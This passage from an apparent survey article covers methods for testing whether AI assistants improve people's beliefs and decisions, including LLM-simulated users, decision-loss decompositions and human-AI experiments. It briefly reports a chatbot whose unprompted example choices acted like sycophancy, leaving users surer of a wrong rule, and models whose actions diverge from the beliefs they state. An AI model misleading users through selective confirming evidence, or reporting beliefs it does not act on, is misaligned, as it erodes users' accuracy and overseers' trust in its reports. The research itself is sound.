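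For five of the six models, the average final answer didn't differ significantly from people's, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average difference, at 0.01 points, yet it missed individual people's answers by 0.82 points on average, the second-largest error of the six. The models changed their answers more often than people did, but usually by less, and they tended to give too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. When the models ranked the comments by how convincing they were, their rankings were almost unrelated to those of the people they were simulating.

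All six models failed when they had to predict a person's first answer from that person's background and personality, and their final answers were then wrong too. Even if researchers supply the real starting belief, errors can build up in longer conversations, because the simulated user's belief after one message is its starting point for the next.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, used language models to predict belief changes without having them play the user. They asked 1,035 people to rate statements such as "Overworking can improve life outcomes" from 0 to 100, before and after talking to an AI adviser. Four language models read the conversations and predicted the final ratings. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Without personal details about the participants, the models were off by 14 to 17 points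 on average.

People's ratings had moved by just under 16 points on average, so predicting that nobody would change their mind would have worked about as well. On a measure that gives large errors more weight, the best model did only slightly better than that prediction, with an error of 20 points compared with about 22.

Moore and colleagues compared their simulated people with real ones who had started with similar beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the version with a separate belief network, 0.145 for an ordinary language model, and 0.151 when another real person's answer was used as the prediction. The simulations' lower error doesn't mean that they are more lifelike than people, because a guess near the middle of people's answers will usually be closer to any one of them than another person's answer is. The researchers describe the differences as small and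 the test as a pilot, since it used one proposition and 76 people.

Another test separated the two versions more clearly. The persuader only repeated that the proposition was true or false. This changed the ordinary language model's belief more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, repetition moved its belief by 89 percentage points, while the arguments moved it by less than one. The version with a belief network responded less to repetition than to arguments. The researchers assumed that people would also respond less to repetition, but they didn't test repetition on people.

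Some researchers ask whether a simulated belief change looks reasonable. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), 45 people read conversations and generally agreed that the language models' beliefs had changed in the right direction and by a sensible amount. But a change can look reasonable even if the person the model simulates would have reacted differently.

### Testing simulated users on belief accuracy

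The table shows what each study compared:

| Study | What people say | How they rate or choose assistants | What they believe | Other comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Correct maths answers |
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Task success |
| Seshadri and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Task success |
| Suh and colleagues | No | Yes | No | None |
| Wang and Hu | No | No | No | Decision to rely on an answer |
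| Pohl and colleagues | No | No | Opinions | Ranking of comments |
| Moore and colleagues | Yes | No | Opinions | None |
| Shen and colleagues | No | No | Opinions | None |

The studies of belief asked about matters of opinion, so they can't show whether simulated users become more accurate when people do. A study of belief accuracy would need questions with known answers. It would ask people and their simulated counterparts the same questions before and after help, and compare each person's answers with their counterpart's.

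Averages could be badly misleading here. Suppose two visitors each think there is a 50% chance that the lift is on the left, which it is. After a chatbot's explanation, one of them goes up to 90%, while the other misunderstands and drops to 30%. The language models that play them both end at 60%. The average belief is 60% in each case, so the simulation seems perfect. But the average Brier score depends on how spread out the beliefs are as well as on their average $\bar{b}$:

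$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-b_i)^2 = (1-\bar{b})^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (b_i - \bar{b})^2$$

For the real visitors this is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, the same as before the explanation, but for the simulated ones it is 0.16. The simulation would show a benefit that the real visitors didn't get. Pohl and colleagues' results suggest that this could easily happen, because their models gave too few extreme answers even when the average was about right.

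The simulated users would need to start from each person's measured belief. Researchers could first show the simulated users the messages the real person received, to test only how they update. They could then let the simulated users hold their own conversations with the assistant. If the simulated users did well with the real messages but badly in their own conversations, the problem would be in what they say to the assistant. The facts should be ones the language model doesn't already know, such as the layout of an invented building. Some of the assistants should give misleading help, since a simulated user that always moves towards the truth would look accurate as long as the help was good.

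The simulated users should also predict individual changes better than assuming that nobody changes their mind would. Even a perfect simulation would have some error, because people don't always give the same answer twice. The researchers could estimate this error by questioning some people twice with no help in between.

Asking the questions affects people, but it doesn't affect simulated users if researchers question them in a separate copy of the conversation. Moore and colleagues warn that people may stick to an answer because they have already given it several times. To check for this, researchers could have another group of people answer only after receiving help. If their answers differ from those of people who were also questioned beforehand, the researchers should include the earlier questions in the simulated users' conversations.

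## Testing whether better beliefs explain better performance

Suppose a machine may have a hidden fault. Shutting it down to check brings a loss of 10, whether or not it is faulty. Leaving it running brings a loss of 100 if it is faulty and no loss if it is sound. The evidence supports a fault probability of 15%, so leaving it running has an expected loss of 15, and shutting it down is the better choice. The same is true for any fault probability above 10%.

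Three operators look at the same evidence:

| Operator | Belief in a fault | Action | Expected loss | Squared belief error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 5% | Keeps running | 15 | 0.01 |
| Omar | 15% | Keeps running | 15 | 0 |
| Kate | 90% | Shuts down | 10 | 0.5625 |

The squared error measures how far each belief is from 15%. Kate performs best but has by far the worst belief. Omar's belief is exactly right, yet he performs no better than Ines. An assistant that moved Ines's belief from 5% to 90% would cut her expected loss by a third but make her squared error 56 times as large.

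An improvement in performance doesn't show that beliefs improved. Even if both improve, one may not have caused the other. The ASE study lacked the measurements and experiments needed to determine whether participants did better because their beliefs were more accurate.

### Where performance gets lost

Ines and Omar lose the same amount for different reasons. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate such reasons by asking a language model for a probability and, in another conversation, for a decision. Let $L(a)$ be the expected loss from action $a$, given the probability that the evidence supports. If $a$ is the action taken, $a_b$ the best action for the reported belief and $a^*$ the best action for the evidence, then

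$$L(a) - L(a^*) = \underbrace{L(a_b) - L(a^*)}_{\text{belief loss}} + \underbrace{L(a) - L(a_b)}_{\text{optimisation residual}}$$

Ines has a belief loss of 5 and no residual, because running the machine is the right choice for someone who believes 5%. Omar has no belief loss and a residual of 5. Kate has neither, because her error doesn't change what she should do. The residual can be negative. Someone who reports 5% but shuts the machine down has a belief loss of 5 and a residual of −5, perhaps because the number they reported isn't the one they acted on.

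Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, divide the belief part further. Suppose the machine is faulty on 8% of shifts and vibrates on half of them. The chance of a fault is 15% when it vibrates and 1% when it doesn't. It is vibrating now, and four operators go wrong in different ways:

| Source of loss | What the operator does | Resulting belief |
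|---|---|---|
| Prior | Thinks only 2.5% of shifts have faults, but updates correctly | 5% |
| Receiver | Misses the vibration and thinks the machine is quiet | 1% |
| Updating | Feels the vibration but doesn't change their belief | 8% |
| Optimisation | Reaches the right belief but keeps the machine running | 15% |

All four operators keep the machine running and lose 15, so we can't tell them apart by their performance. But they need different help. An assistant could tell the first operator how common faults are, point out the vibration to the second, explain to the third what vibration implies, and go through the costs with the fourth.

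To tell the losses apart, researchers could ask operators before the shift how common faults are, then ask whether the machine is vibrating and how likely a fault is. They could compare the last answer with the one Bayes' rule gives from the operator's earlier answers, and the operator's action with the stated belief. Asking these questions may change what operators notice. Hullman and colleagues say that estimating the separate losses without bias still needs work.

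### When researchers record only decisions

Many studies don't measure people's beliefs. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that can be used with decisions alone. The method compares people with an ideal decision-maker who makes perfect use of the available information.

Without checking for vibration, the ideal operator would always run the machine and lose 8 per shift on average, which is the *baseline*. If they checked, they would shut the machine down when it vibrates and lose 5.5 on average, which is the *benchmark*. The information is therefore worth 2.5 per shift.

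Researchers then calculate a *calibrated* score, which is what the ideal operator would achieve if they saw only the real operator's actions and knew how often each action went with a fault. Suppose an operator always gets it backwards, running the machine when it vibrates and shutting it down when it is quiet. They lose 12.5 per shift, but someone who saw their actions could do the opposite and lose 5.5. The operator has clearly noticed the vibration and drawn the wrong conclusion about what to do. With scores as negative losses, the two parts are

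$$\text{belief loss} = \frac{\text{benchmark} - \text{calibrated}}{\text{benchmark} - \text{baseline}} \qquad \text{optimisation loss} = \frac{\text{calibrated} - \text{actual}}{\text{benchmark} - \text{baseline}}$$

This operator's belief loss is zero and their optimisation loss is 2.8, or 280% of what the information is worth.

The method works less well for ordinary mistakes. Suppose Omar always knows the right probability but shuts down on only 60% of the shifts when he should. He loses 6.5 on average. Someone who saw only his actions could do no better than copy them, so his calibrated score equals his actual score. The method therefore assigns him a belief loss of 40% and no optimisation loss, although his beliefs are perfect. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a choice between two actions reveals little about beliefs, and suggest offering more options or asking for beliefs directly.

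They applied the method to an earlier experiment in which participants saw charts of a fantasy sports team's likely scores with and without a new player. Participants decided whether to pay for the player and estimated how likely the team was to score higher with the player. Their decisions came close to the benchmark. But if they had made the best decision for each probability they reported, they would have done worse, with scores nearer the baseline. These scores improved considerably after the researchers corrected for consistent errors in the reports. So participants had learned a lot from the charts but had trouble expressing it as the probability the researchers asked for. The decision also required a slightly different probability, the chance of winning with the new player rather than the chance of outscoring the old team. An evaluator who relied on the raw reports would have underestimated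 what people had learned.

A good result can also look less impressive when compared with a baseline. In a study of when to leave for a bus, about 80% of decisions made with the best chart earned more than 90% of the maximum. Wu and colleagues found that someone who ignored the charts and always left at the best fixed time would have earned 90% to 96% of the maximum, depending on the scenario.

A similar analysis applies when an AI recommends an answer and a person decides whether to accept it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish following the AI too often or too rarely from following it on the wrong occasions. Suppose an operator and an AI disagree on 100 shifts. On 60 of them the machine vibrates and the AI is right 54 times, while on the other 40 it is right only 16 times. Following the AI only when the machine vibrates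 gives 78 correct decisions. An operator who follows it on 60 shifts chosen at random gets about 54. This operator relies on the AI as often as they should, so the entire loss comes from not knowing when the AI is likely to be right.

### What participants need to know

Omar's choice is a mistake only if he knows the costs. If he thinks an undetected fault costs 50, he should keep the machine running whenever the probability of a fault is below 20%. Researchers who hadn't told him the true cost would record an optimisation loss caused by their own omission.

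Hullman and colleagues therefore argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best one. Participants need to know the possible actions and states, and how the researchers will score each result. They also need either the probability of each state or enough information to calculate it, such as how common faults are and how often faulty and sound machines each vibrate. Labelled examples can provide this information if exact figures would be too complicated.

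Few studies meet this standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. Even with enough information, participants may skip or misunderstand the instructions, so a poor result may reflect confusion about the task.

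### Does the report guide the action?

An optimisation residual can mean that someone chose badly given the belief they reported, or that they acted on a different belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers two ways to check whether the person could have acted on the reported belief, without knowing how they value the outcomes.

The *sufficiency* test asks whether an action contains information about the truth that the report leaves out. Suppose an operator reports a 15% chance of a fault on 200 shifts, shuts the machine down on 100 of them and runs it on the other 100:

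| What guides the action | Faults when shut down | Faults when kept running |
|---|---|---|
| The reported belief, plus random slips | 15 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Something the report leaves out | 25 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

The reports are well calibrated in both rows, since 30 of the 200 shifts have faults. But in the bottom row, the operator's actions separate riskier shifts from safer ones. The operator may have heard a grinding noise and acted on it without including it in the reported number. The test doesn't require accurate beliefs. If each group of 100 shifts had 30 faults, the operator would underestimate the danger but still pass.

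The *monotonicity* test asks whether choices shift in the right order. An operator who shuts down on 40% of shifts after reporting 10% shouldn't shut down on only 20% after reporting 30%. With more than two actions, the rule has to be looser, because an operator who can also order a quick inspection may do so most often at middling probabilities. Let $q_a(p)$ be how often the person takes action $a$ after reporting $p$, and $d_a$ how much better that action is when there is a fault than when there isn't. The test requires that

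$$\sum_a q_a(p)\, d_a \;\leq\; \sum_a q_a(p')\, d_a \qquad \text{whenever } p < p'$$

Researchers look for any set of values of $d_a$ that would make the person's choices fit, and the person fails the test if no such set exists. Researchers don't need to know the actual values.

Yamin and colleagues prove that someone who passes both tests is indistinguishable, on the recorded data, from a roughly rational person who believes what they report. They describe passing as closer to failing to disprove the report than to proving it. Because the tests don't assume the true costs, Omar could pass while running the machine at 15%, as long as he shut it down more often at higher probabilities. Someone could also decide by instinct and then pick a number to match, such as 5% after running the machine and 20% after shutting it down. They would pass sufficiency because the report reveals the action,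 and monotonicity because higher reports go with more shutdowns, even though the action determined the report.

### What language models did

Yamin and colleagues tested four language models on four medical tasks, such as judging whether a patient had heart disease. The models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For each patient, a model gave a probability in one conversation and either gave a diagnosis or chose not to in another.

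All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, but by very different amounts. The researchers measured how much adding the action to the probability improved predictions of the patient's true condition. It reduced the prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other models. In four of the 16 combinations, it didn't reduce the error at all, so a failed test can mean very little in practice. Nine combinations clearly passed the monotonicity test, and only Llama on infant fever clearly failed it. The other six were consistent with choices that moved in the right order or stayed the same.

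Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, take a less strict approach and treat reports and decisions as imperfect signs of one hidden belief. They asked models 16 questions about each case, including requests for a probability, yes-or-no decisions and bets at different odds. The cases came from kidney screening, the deception game Werewolf and predictions of social science results. They inferred a single number for a model's belief from some of its answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put a pair of answers in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time. Stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the hidden belief.

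Models can nevertheless learn to make better decisions without reporting better beliefs. Sun and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on three tasks, one of which was deciding whether to issue a hail warning. Rewarding only good decisions improved the decisions but hardly improved the stated probabilities. Rewarding only accurate probabilities improved the probabilities, but improved decisions much less when the researchers asked for them in a separate conversation. A small Llama model showed the same pattern. The researchers suspect that training on decisions teaches models a shortcut that skips estimating probabilities, though the results don't show that people do the same.

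### Using the tests on people

A person remembers the first question, unlike a language model asked in two separate conversations. Someone who has just said "15%" may choose an action to be consistent with that answer, and so pass a test they would have failed if nobody had asked. Researchers could ask for the report and the action on different days, with the case slightly disguised, but people may change their minds in between.

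People also round their answers. Suppose an operator believes the chance of a fault is 8% on some shifts and 12% on others, reports "10%" on all of them, and shuts the machine down only on the riskier ones. If the beliefs are accurate, 12% of the shifts with a shutdown and 8% of the others will have faults, so the operator fails the sufficiency test despite acting on their beliefs perfectly.

The tests also need many observations. In the delegation experiment by Biswas and colleagues, each participant made only ten choices per task, too few to compare one person's actions at each level of belief. Pooling participants creates a new problem. Suppose an expert and a novice both report a 15% chance of a fault, but the real chance is 20% in the expert's cases and 10% in the novice's. If the expert always shuts down at 15% and the novice never does, the pooled data will show a higher rate of faults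 when participants shut down than when they don't, although each person acts only on their own report.

Longer experiments are feasible when the judgements are quick. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 people reported a belief before and after an AI's recommendation in each of 160 rounds, and half finished within 40 minutes. Collecting that many reports from someone learning their way around a building would be much harder.

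### Changing the task after the help

Even a report that guides the action doesn't show that the assistant improved performance by improving beliefs. If operators lose less with an assistant, researchers could test why by letting it analyse the evidence, then removing the assistant and changing the decision before the operator acts. If shutting down now costs 50, operators should do it only when the fault probability is above 50%. Kate still shuts down and loses 50, while Ines and Omar run the machine and lose 15. If the assistant had only told an operator to shut down, the operator wouldn't know that the advice no longer applied.

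If operators who had the assistant's help do better on the new task than those who had none, the help gave them something they could reuse, which may well be a more accurate belief. If they don't do better, their beliefs may not have improved, or they may be unable to use a probability in the new task. Telling a third group the correct probability would help distinguish these explanations. If this group does well and the operators who had help do not, the assistant probably improved the original decisions without improving beliefs.

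Changing only the costs may make the test too easy. When Sun and colleagues trained a model on decisions at four probability thresholds, its decisions also improved at five thresholds that weren't in the training, although its stated beliefs improved little. A better test would require a different kind of decision, such as which of two machines to repair first or how many spare parts to order.

### Supplying the belief

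Another approach is to give everyone the same belief and see whether the assistance still helps. In the lunar lander game, a voice could tell all the players the craft's true tilt while half of them also saw the exaggerated line. If that half still flew better, the line must help in some way other than correcting their belief about the tilt, perhaps by prompting a faster reaction. If the advantage disappeared, more accurate beliefs would plausibly explain the original improvement. However, the advantage might also disappear because the voice made the game too easy, so the researchers would need to keep it hard enough that players still made mistakes.

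Sun and colleagues similarly gave GPT-5.5 the probability and asked it only for the decision. With medium reasoning, it reliably chose the best action. This suggests that its earlier optimisation residuals arose because it acted on something other than the probability it reported. Without reasoning, it still chose an action other than the best one in 10% to 13% of cases, so it probably had trouble applying the costs.

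Economists often change people's beliefs by giving them information, then measure the effect on what they do. *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) distinguishes designs in which one group gets no information from designs in which both groups get information with different values. Researchers could show each operator of the machine one of two honest expert estimates, 5% or 15%, in the same format. Because every operator sees a number, a difference in how often the two groups shut the machine down can't come from just receiving a message. The difference would show that beliefs affect decisions, but not how much of the assistant's benefit came from beliefs. Estimates of 15% and 90% might produce no difference, though, since both are above the 10% threshold.

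### Questioning only some of the participants

Asking participants about their beliefs makes all of these experiments easier to interpret, but the questions may change performance. As in the phone study outlined earlier, researchers can check this by questioning only a random subset of each group. If the assistant reduces losses by 4 per shift with or without questions, researchers can reasonably treat the questioned operators' beliefs as representative of everyone's. If the reduction is 4 with questions but only 1 without them, the questions probably drew operators' attention to the evidence the assistant was displaying.

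### Help that contains no information

An assistant may improve performance because people try harder or feel more confident when they have one. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) argues for testing AI systems against a sham version, as medical researchers test drugs against sugar pills. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023) reported that participants with a fake AI system performed better and responded faster, even when the researchers had told them it would perform poorly.

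The sham should attract as much attention as the real help without containing useful information. For the visitor who doesn't know which entrance they used, a sham phone assistant could name walls as often as the real one names landmarks. If both shorten the journey equally, information about the visitor's position isn't the reason. If only the real one does, its information matters, although the visitor might still be following directions without learning where they are. The test also needs a group without a phone, because a sham can do harm. A warning lamp that flashed at random would mislead operators who trusted it, so a real lamp would seem useful by comparison even if it achieved nothing.

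*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested whether written explanations of an AI model's predictions helped people judge how large the model's error was. As a sham, it also tested explanations taken from a different case. Accuracy was 45.0% without a written explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the sham, and none of these differences was significant. Average confidence was highest with the real explanation and nearly as high with the sham, so much of the added confidence seems to have come from having an explanation rather than from its content.

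### Mediation analysis

Researchers who have already run a simpler experiment sometimes try to find the cause with statistics. *Mediation analysis* splits the effect of a treatment into a part that passes through some intermediate variable, here the person's belief, and a part that doesn't. Let $Y(t, m)$ be a person's performance with belief $m$, where $t$ is 1 with help and 0 without it. Let $M(1)$ and $M(0)$ be the beliefs they would hold with and without help. The average effect is then

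$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0))\big]}_{\text{through belief}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))\big]}_{\text{other routes}}$$

The term $Y(1, M(0))$ is the performance of someone who has AI assistance but keeps the belief they would have had without it. Nobody can observe this, so researchers have to estimate it from data on other people.

Suppose help raises the share of successful landings by 10 percentage points and improves players' average Brier score by 0.05. Suppose also that, within each group, players whose Brier score is 0.01 better land successfully 1.2 percentage points more often. A simple mediation analysis would attribute $5 \times 1.2 = 6$ of the 10 points to better beliefs and 4 to other effects of the help.

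Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, show that this has two requirements. Who gets help must be as good as random, and so must beliefs among people with the same help and the same measured background. An experiment can guarantee only the first. Skilled players probably both judge the tilt better and land better, so the 1.2 points partly reflect skill, and 6 points is an overestimate. Measuring skill beforehand reduces this problem, but it doesn't deal with side effects of the help. For example, a smoother picture might leave players less tired, which would improve their judgement and their steering separately. Imai and colleagues recommend calculating how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to change the conclusion.

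In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), AI-written explanations raised people's trust in an AI by 0.255 points, and the analysis attributed nearly all of that (0.239) to a feeling of understanding the AI better. The researchers caution that they measured this feeling without manipulating it, so the result doesn't establish that the feeling caused the increase in trust. Participants who simply liked the explanations might have rated both their understanding and their trust higher.

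Some researchers skip the formal analysis and show only that the treatment changed the intermediate variable. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024), in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, prove that this can neither establish nor rule out a mechanism without further assumptions. Suppose an assistant improves newcomers' beliefs without improving their landings, while experienced players land better because the picture is smoother, with no change in their beliefs. On average, both beliefs and landings improve, but nobody lands better because of a better belief. An assistant could also correct some players' beliefs and worsen others', changing how everyone flies while leaving the average belief unchanged. An unchanged average rules out beliefs as the mechanism only if we assume that the help moves everyone's beliefs in the same direction, if at all. The doubled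 tilt line violates this assumption when some players misread it and others read it correctly.

Kwon and Roth (2024), in *Testing Mechanisms*, ask only whether a mechanism could explain the whole effect, which takes fewer assumptions to test. Suppose 40 of 100 players without help know which way the craft is tilting, compared with 50 of 100 with help. If help never turns a correct belief into a wrong one, it changed the beliefs of about 10 players in every 100. If successful landings rise by 25 in every 100, at least 15 players in every 100 must have benefited in some other way. If landings rise by only 8 in every 100, better beliefs could explain all of the improvement, but so could something else.

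This calculation doesn't require beliefs to be as good as randomly assigned, and Kwon and Roth also have a version that allows help to mislead a limited share of people. But the calculation sorts beliefs into a few categories. A player whose confidence in the right direction rises from 55% to 95% counts as correct both times, although the change may make them act much sooner. Researchers would then attribute the better landing to another route when a better belief caused it. Finer categories reduce this error but require more participants.

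## What studies find when they measure both

Few researchers have run experiments that could show whether better beliefs cause better performance. Many more have measured both in the same people and reported how strongly the two were correlated. Most of these studies measure situation awareness in pilots, drivers and other operators, but several recent experiments involve people who get help from an AI.

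### Situation awareness and performance

Researchers who measure both how well each participant understood the situation (situation awareness) and how well each did the task can calculate the correlation between the two, $r$. It is 1 when the two rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) collected 678 such correlations from 77 papers, which used ten measures of situation awareness. The average was 0.26. The correlations varied far more than chance would explain, and the plausible range for a single one ran from −0.15, where people who understand the situation better tend to do slightly worse, to 0.60.

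To see what 0.26 means, pick two participants at random. If both measures follow bell curves, the one with better situation awareness also performs better with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This is 58% when $r$ is 0.26, only a little better than tossing a coin. It is 45% at the bottom of the plausible range and 70% at the top.

A more recent meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), pooled 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and reports a moderately positive relation between situation awareness and performance. Only some of its 265 effect sizes concern performance; others concern seven influences on situation awareness, such as the type of task.

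The correlation may look weak partly because the measurements are noisy. The air traffic control instructors described earlier answered only six questions per technique, and someone who understands the traffic well can easily get one or two of six wrong. Random error makes a correlation look smaller than it is. If half of the variation in awareness scores and 30% of the variation in performance scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.44 would appear as 0.26. Nobody knows how much noise the scores in the 77 papers contain, but better questions would probably show a somewhat stronger correlation.

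### A dispute over which results to count

Endsley's review, the source of the sensitivity figures for SAGAT and SPAM, reported much higher average correlations with performance, 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) objected that Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. (Their critique has an earlier date because Endsley's review was online before it was in print.) Endsley also scored each paper on how well situation awareness predicted performance, and gave full marks if at least one correlation was significant, however many were not.

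This inflates the average because the typical study had only 24 participants, and with so few people a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.29, every significant result would overestimate it. A single test would have a 41% chance of being significant, but a paper that reported three independent tests would have an 80% chance of at least one significant result.

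Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the papers and averaged all 241 correlations, including the 124 that were not significant, and got 0.29. They calculate that leaving out the nonsignificant ones made the average 56% too high.

Endsley's reason for the method was that "Not all SA is relevant to all performance measures," which is fair. A driver's knowledge of the car behind may have nothing to do with how well they stay in their lane, and an average that includes such pairs will understate how much the relevant knowledge matters. But significance is a poor test of relevance, because a relevant pair may not reach it in a small study and an irrelevant pair may reach it by chance. Researchers could instead state in advance which questions bear on which performance measures. Even 0.29 may be slightly too high, since it leaves out non-significant results that papers mentioned without giving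 a number.

### What a correlation says about one assistant

Suppose an evaluator finds that a new assistant improves performance and wants to know whether it also improved situation awareness. An average correlation of 0.26 is little help. It compares different people working under the same conditions, whereas an assistant changes the conditions. Here are two drivers, with and without an assistant:

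| Driver | Assistant | Questions about the road answered correctly | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | No | 60% | 50 |
| Paul | No | 80% | 60 |
| Nadia | Yes | 40% | 70 |
| Paul | Yes | 60% | 80 |

Paul knows more about the road than Nadia and drives better, both with the assistant and without it. A researcher who looked at either condition alone would find a positive correlation between knowledge and driving. But the assistant made both of them drive better and know less about the road.

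The correlation means that situation awareness tends to go with good performance, so an evaluator has some reason to hope that an assistant that improves one will improve the other. But the range from −0.15 to 0.60 is so wide that the evaluator would have to measure both for this assistant and this task. Bakdash and colleagues warn designers that better situation awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. An evaluator can't safely infer better awareness from better performance either.

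### Judging ages with an AI's estimate

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, measured people's beliefs during a task, with and without AI help. They showed 732 participants 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person in each was over 21. Half of the people pictured were. For 493 participants, half of the photographs came with an AI's probability estimate. The researchers paid participants for accuracy using the binarized rule, without explaining it in detail.

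The study measured performance by how often people's reported belief fell on the correct side of 50%. The AI raised this by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Because this is a coarse score of the belief itself, performance and belief accuracy can differ only a little, and they do so when the performance measure misses how sure people are.

People could have gained much more from the AI. It was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and participants knew it was better than the average person. Even so, 68% of those who had its help did worse than they would have by simply following it. One reason is that people overestimated their own accuracy. Without help, 79.5% were overconfident, and on average their confidence was 10.6 points higher than their accuracy.

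Participants whose confidence matched their accuracy made better use of the AI. A one-standard-deviation improvement in this match added about 1.4 points to the benefit of AI help. Overconfident people lost most on photographs the AI judged correctly, while less confident people lost most on those it got wrong. People's beliefs about their own ability therefore mattered, as well as their beliefs about the faces. Caplin and colleagues didn't assign people to be well calibrated, so some other trait could explain both the calibration and the gain. That explanation is less likely because the result held after they adjusted for participants' unaided accuracy and reasoning test scores.

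Their measure of calibration also lets opposite errors cancel out, because it compares a person's average confidence with their average accuracy. Someone who was far too sure about some photographs and far too unsure about others could still get a perfect score.

### A large gain from help that people underuse

People can do much better with an AI even if they give its answers too little weight. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, reanalysed the ChatBench experiment, in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the response of GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. Across 2,199 pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, but the researchers estimate that workers gave the AI only 28.5%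 of the weight that Bayes' rule prescribes.

The weight applies to log odds. Suppose a worker is choosing between two answers and is 70% sure of one, and an AI that is right 88% of the time picks the other. If the worker's evidence and the AI's are independent, the worker's new belief $b$ in their own answer satisfies

$$\ln\frac{b}{1-b} = \ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} - w \ln\frac{0.88}{0.12}$$

Bayes' rule sets $w$ to 1, which lowers the worker's confidence in their answer to 24%, so they should switch. With $w$ at 0.285, their confidence is still 57%, so they keep an answer that is probably wrong. But a worker who started out less than 64% sure would still switch. Many people start out unsure, so a small weight can still come with a large gain.

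GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the workers it helped. When a worker's first answer differed from GPT-4o's, the worker adopted GPT-4o's about 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and GPT-4o's record on the question. The rule picked GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and would have raised accuracy by another 2.6 points.

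The 0.285 figure is inferred from first ratings and final answers, so it has the weaknesses of any belief inferred from actions. The researchers calculated how much weight the AI's answer should get from how often that AI got the same question right over up to 50 attempts. Workers couldn't see this record, so some of their underweighting may reflect missing information rather than distrust. Workers could also read the AI's reasoning, which the simulated rule ignored. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers, so they seem to have got something useful from the reasoning.

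### Growing surer of the wrong rule

In these two experiments, AI help made people more accurate on average. In an experiment from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, 557 people talked to a chatbot, and many grew more confident without finding the right answer. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Between rounds, the chatbot showed them another sequence.

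Someone who suspects that the numbers must increase by 2 learns nothing from 8-10-12, which fits both that rule and the true one. The sequence 2-8-14 would show them that they are wrong. The researchers gave the chatbot, GPT-5.1, different instructions for choosing sequences:

| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
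| Chosen to contradict the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about which to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With no special instructions, the chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm whatever people thought. About 94% of its users ended with the wrong rule, but their average confidence rose. Most people who saw random sequences also got the rule wrong, but they became much less confident, which would improve their belief score.

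The result resembles those of the simulations of ideal reasoners and sycophantic chatbots, in which true but selective evidence was enough to mislead. But the difference between confirming and contradicting sequences (8.4% and 14.1%) could be due to chance. Some participants also left early, with 16.1% of the random group giving no final rating, against 1.8% of the confirming group. This can't explain the gap in confidence, because even if every missing person in the random group had become 40 points more confident, the group's average would still have fallen by about 41 points. The experiment had no group that worked without a chatbot, so it shows that the choice of examples matters but doesn't show that people would have done better alone.

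### Finished code and later knowledge

Some researchers test what people know once they can no longer use the AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

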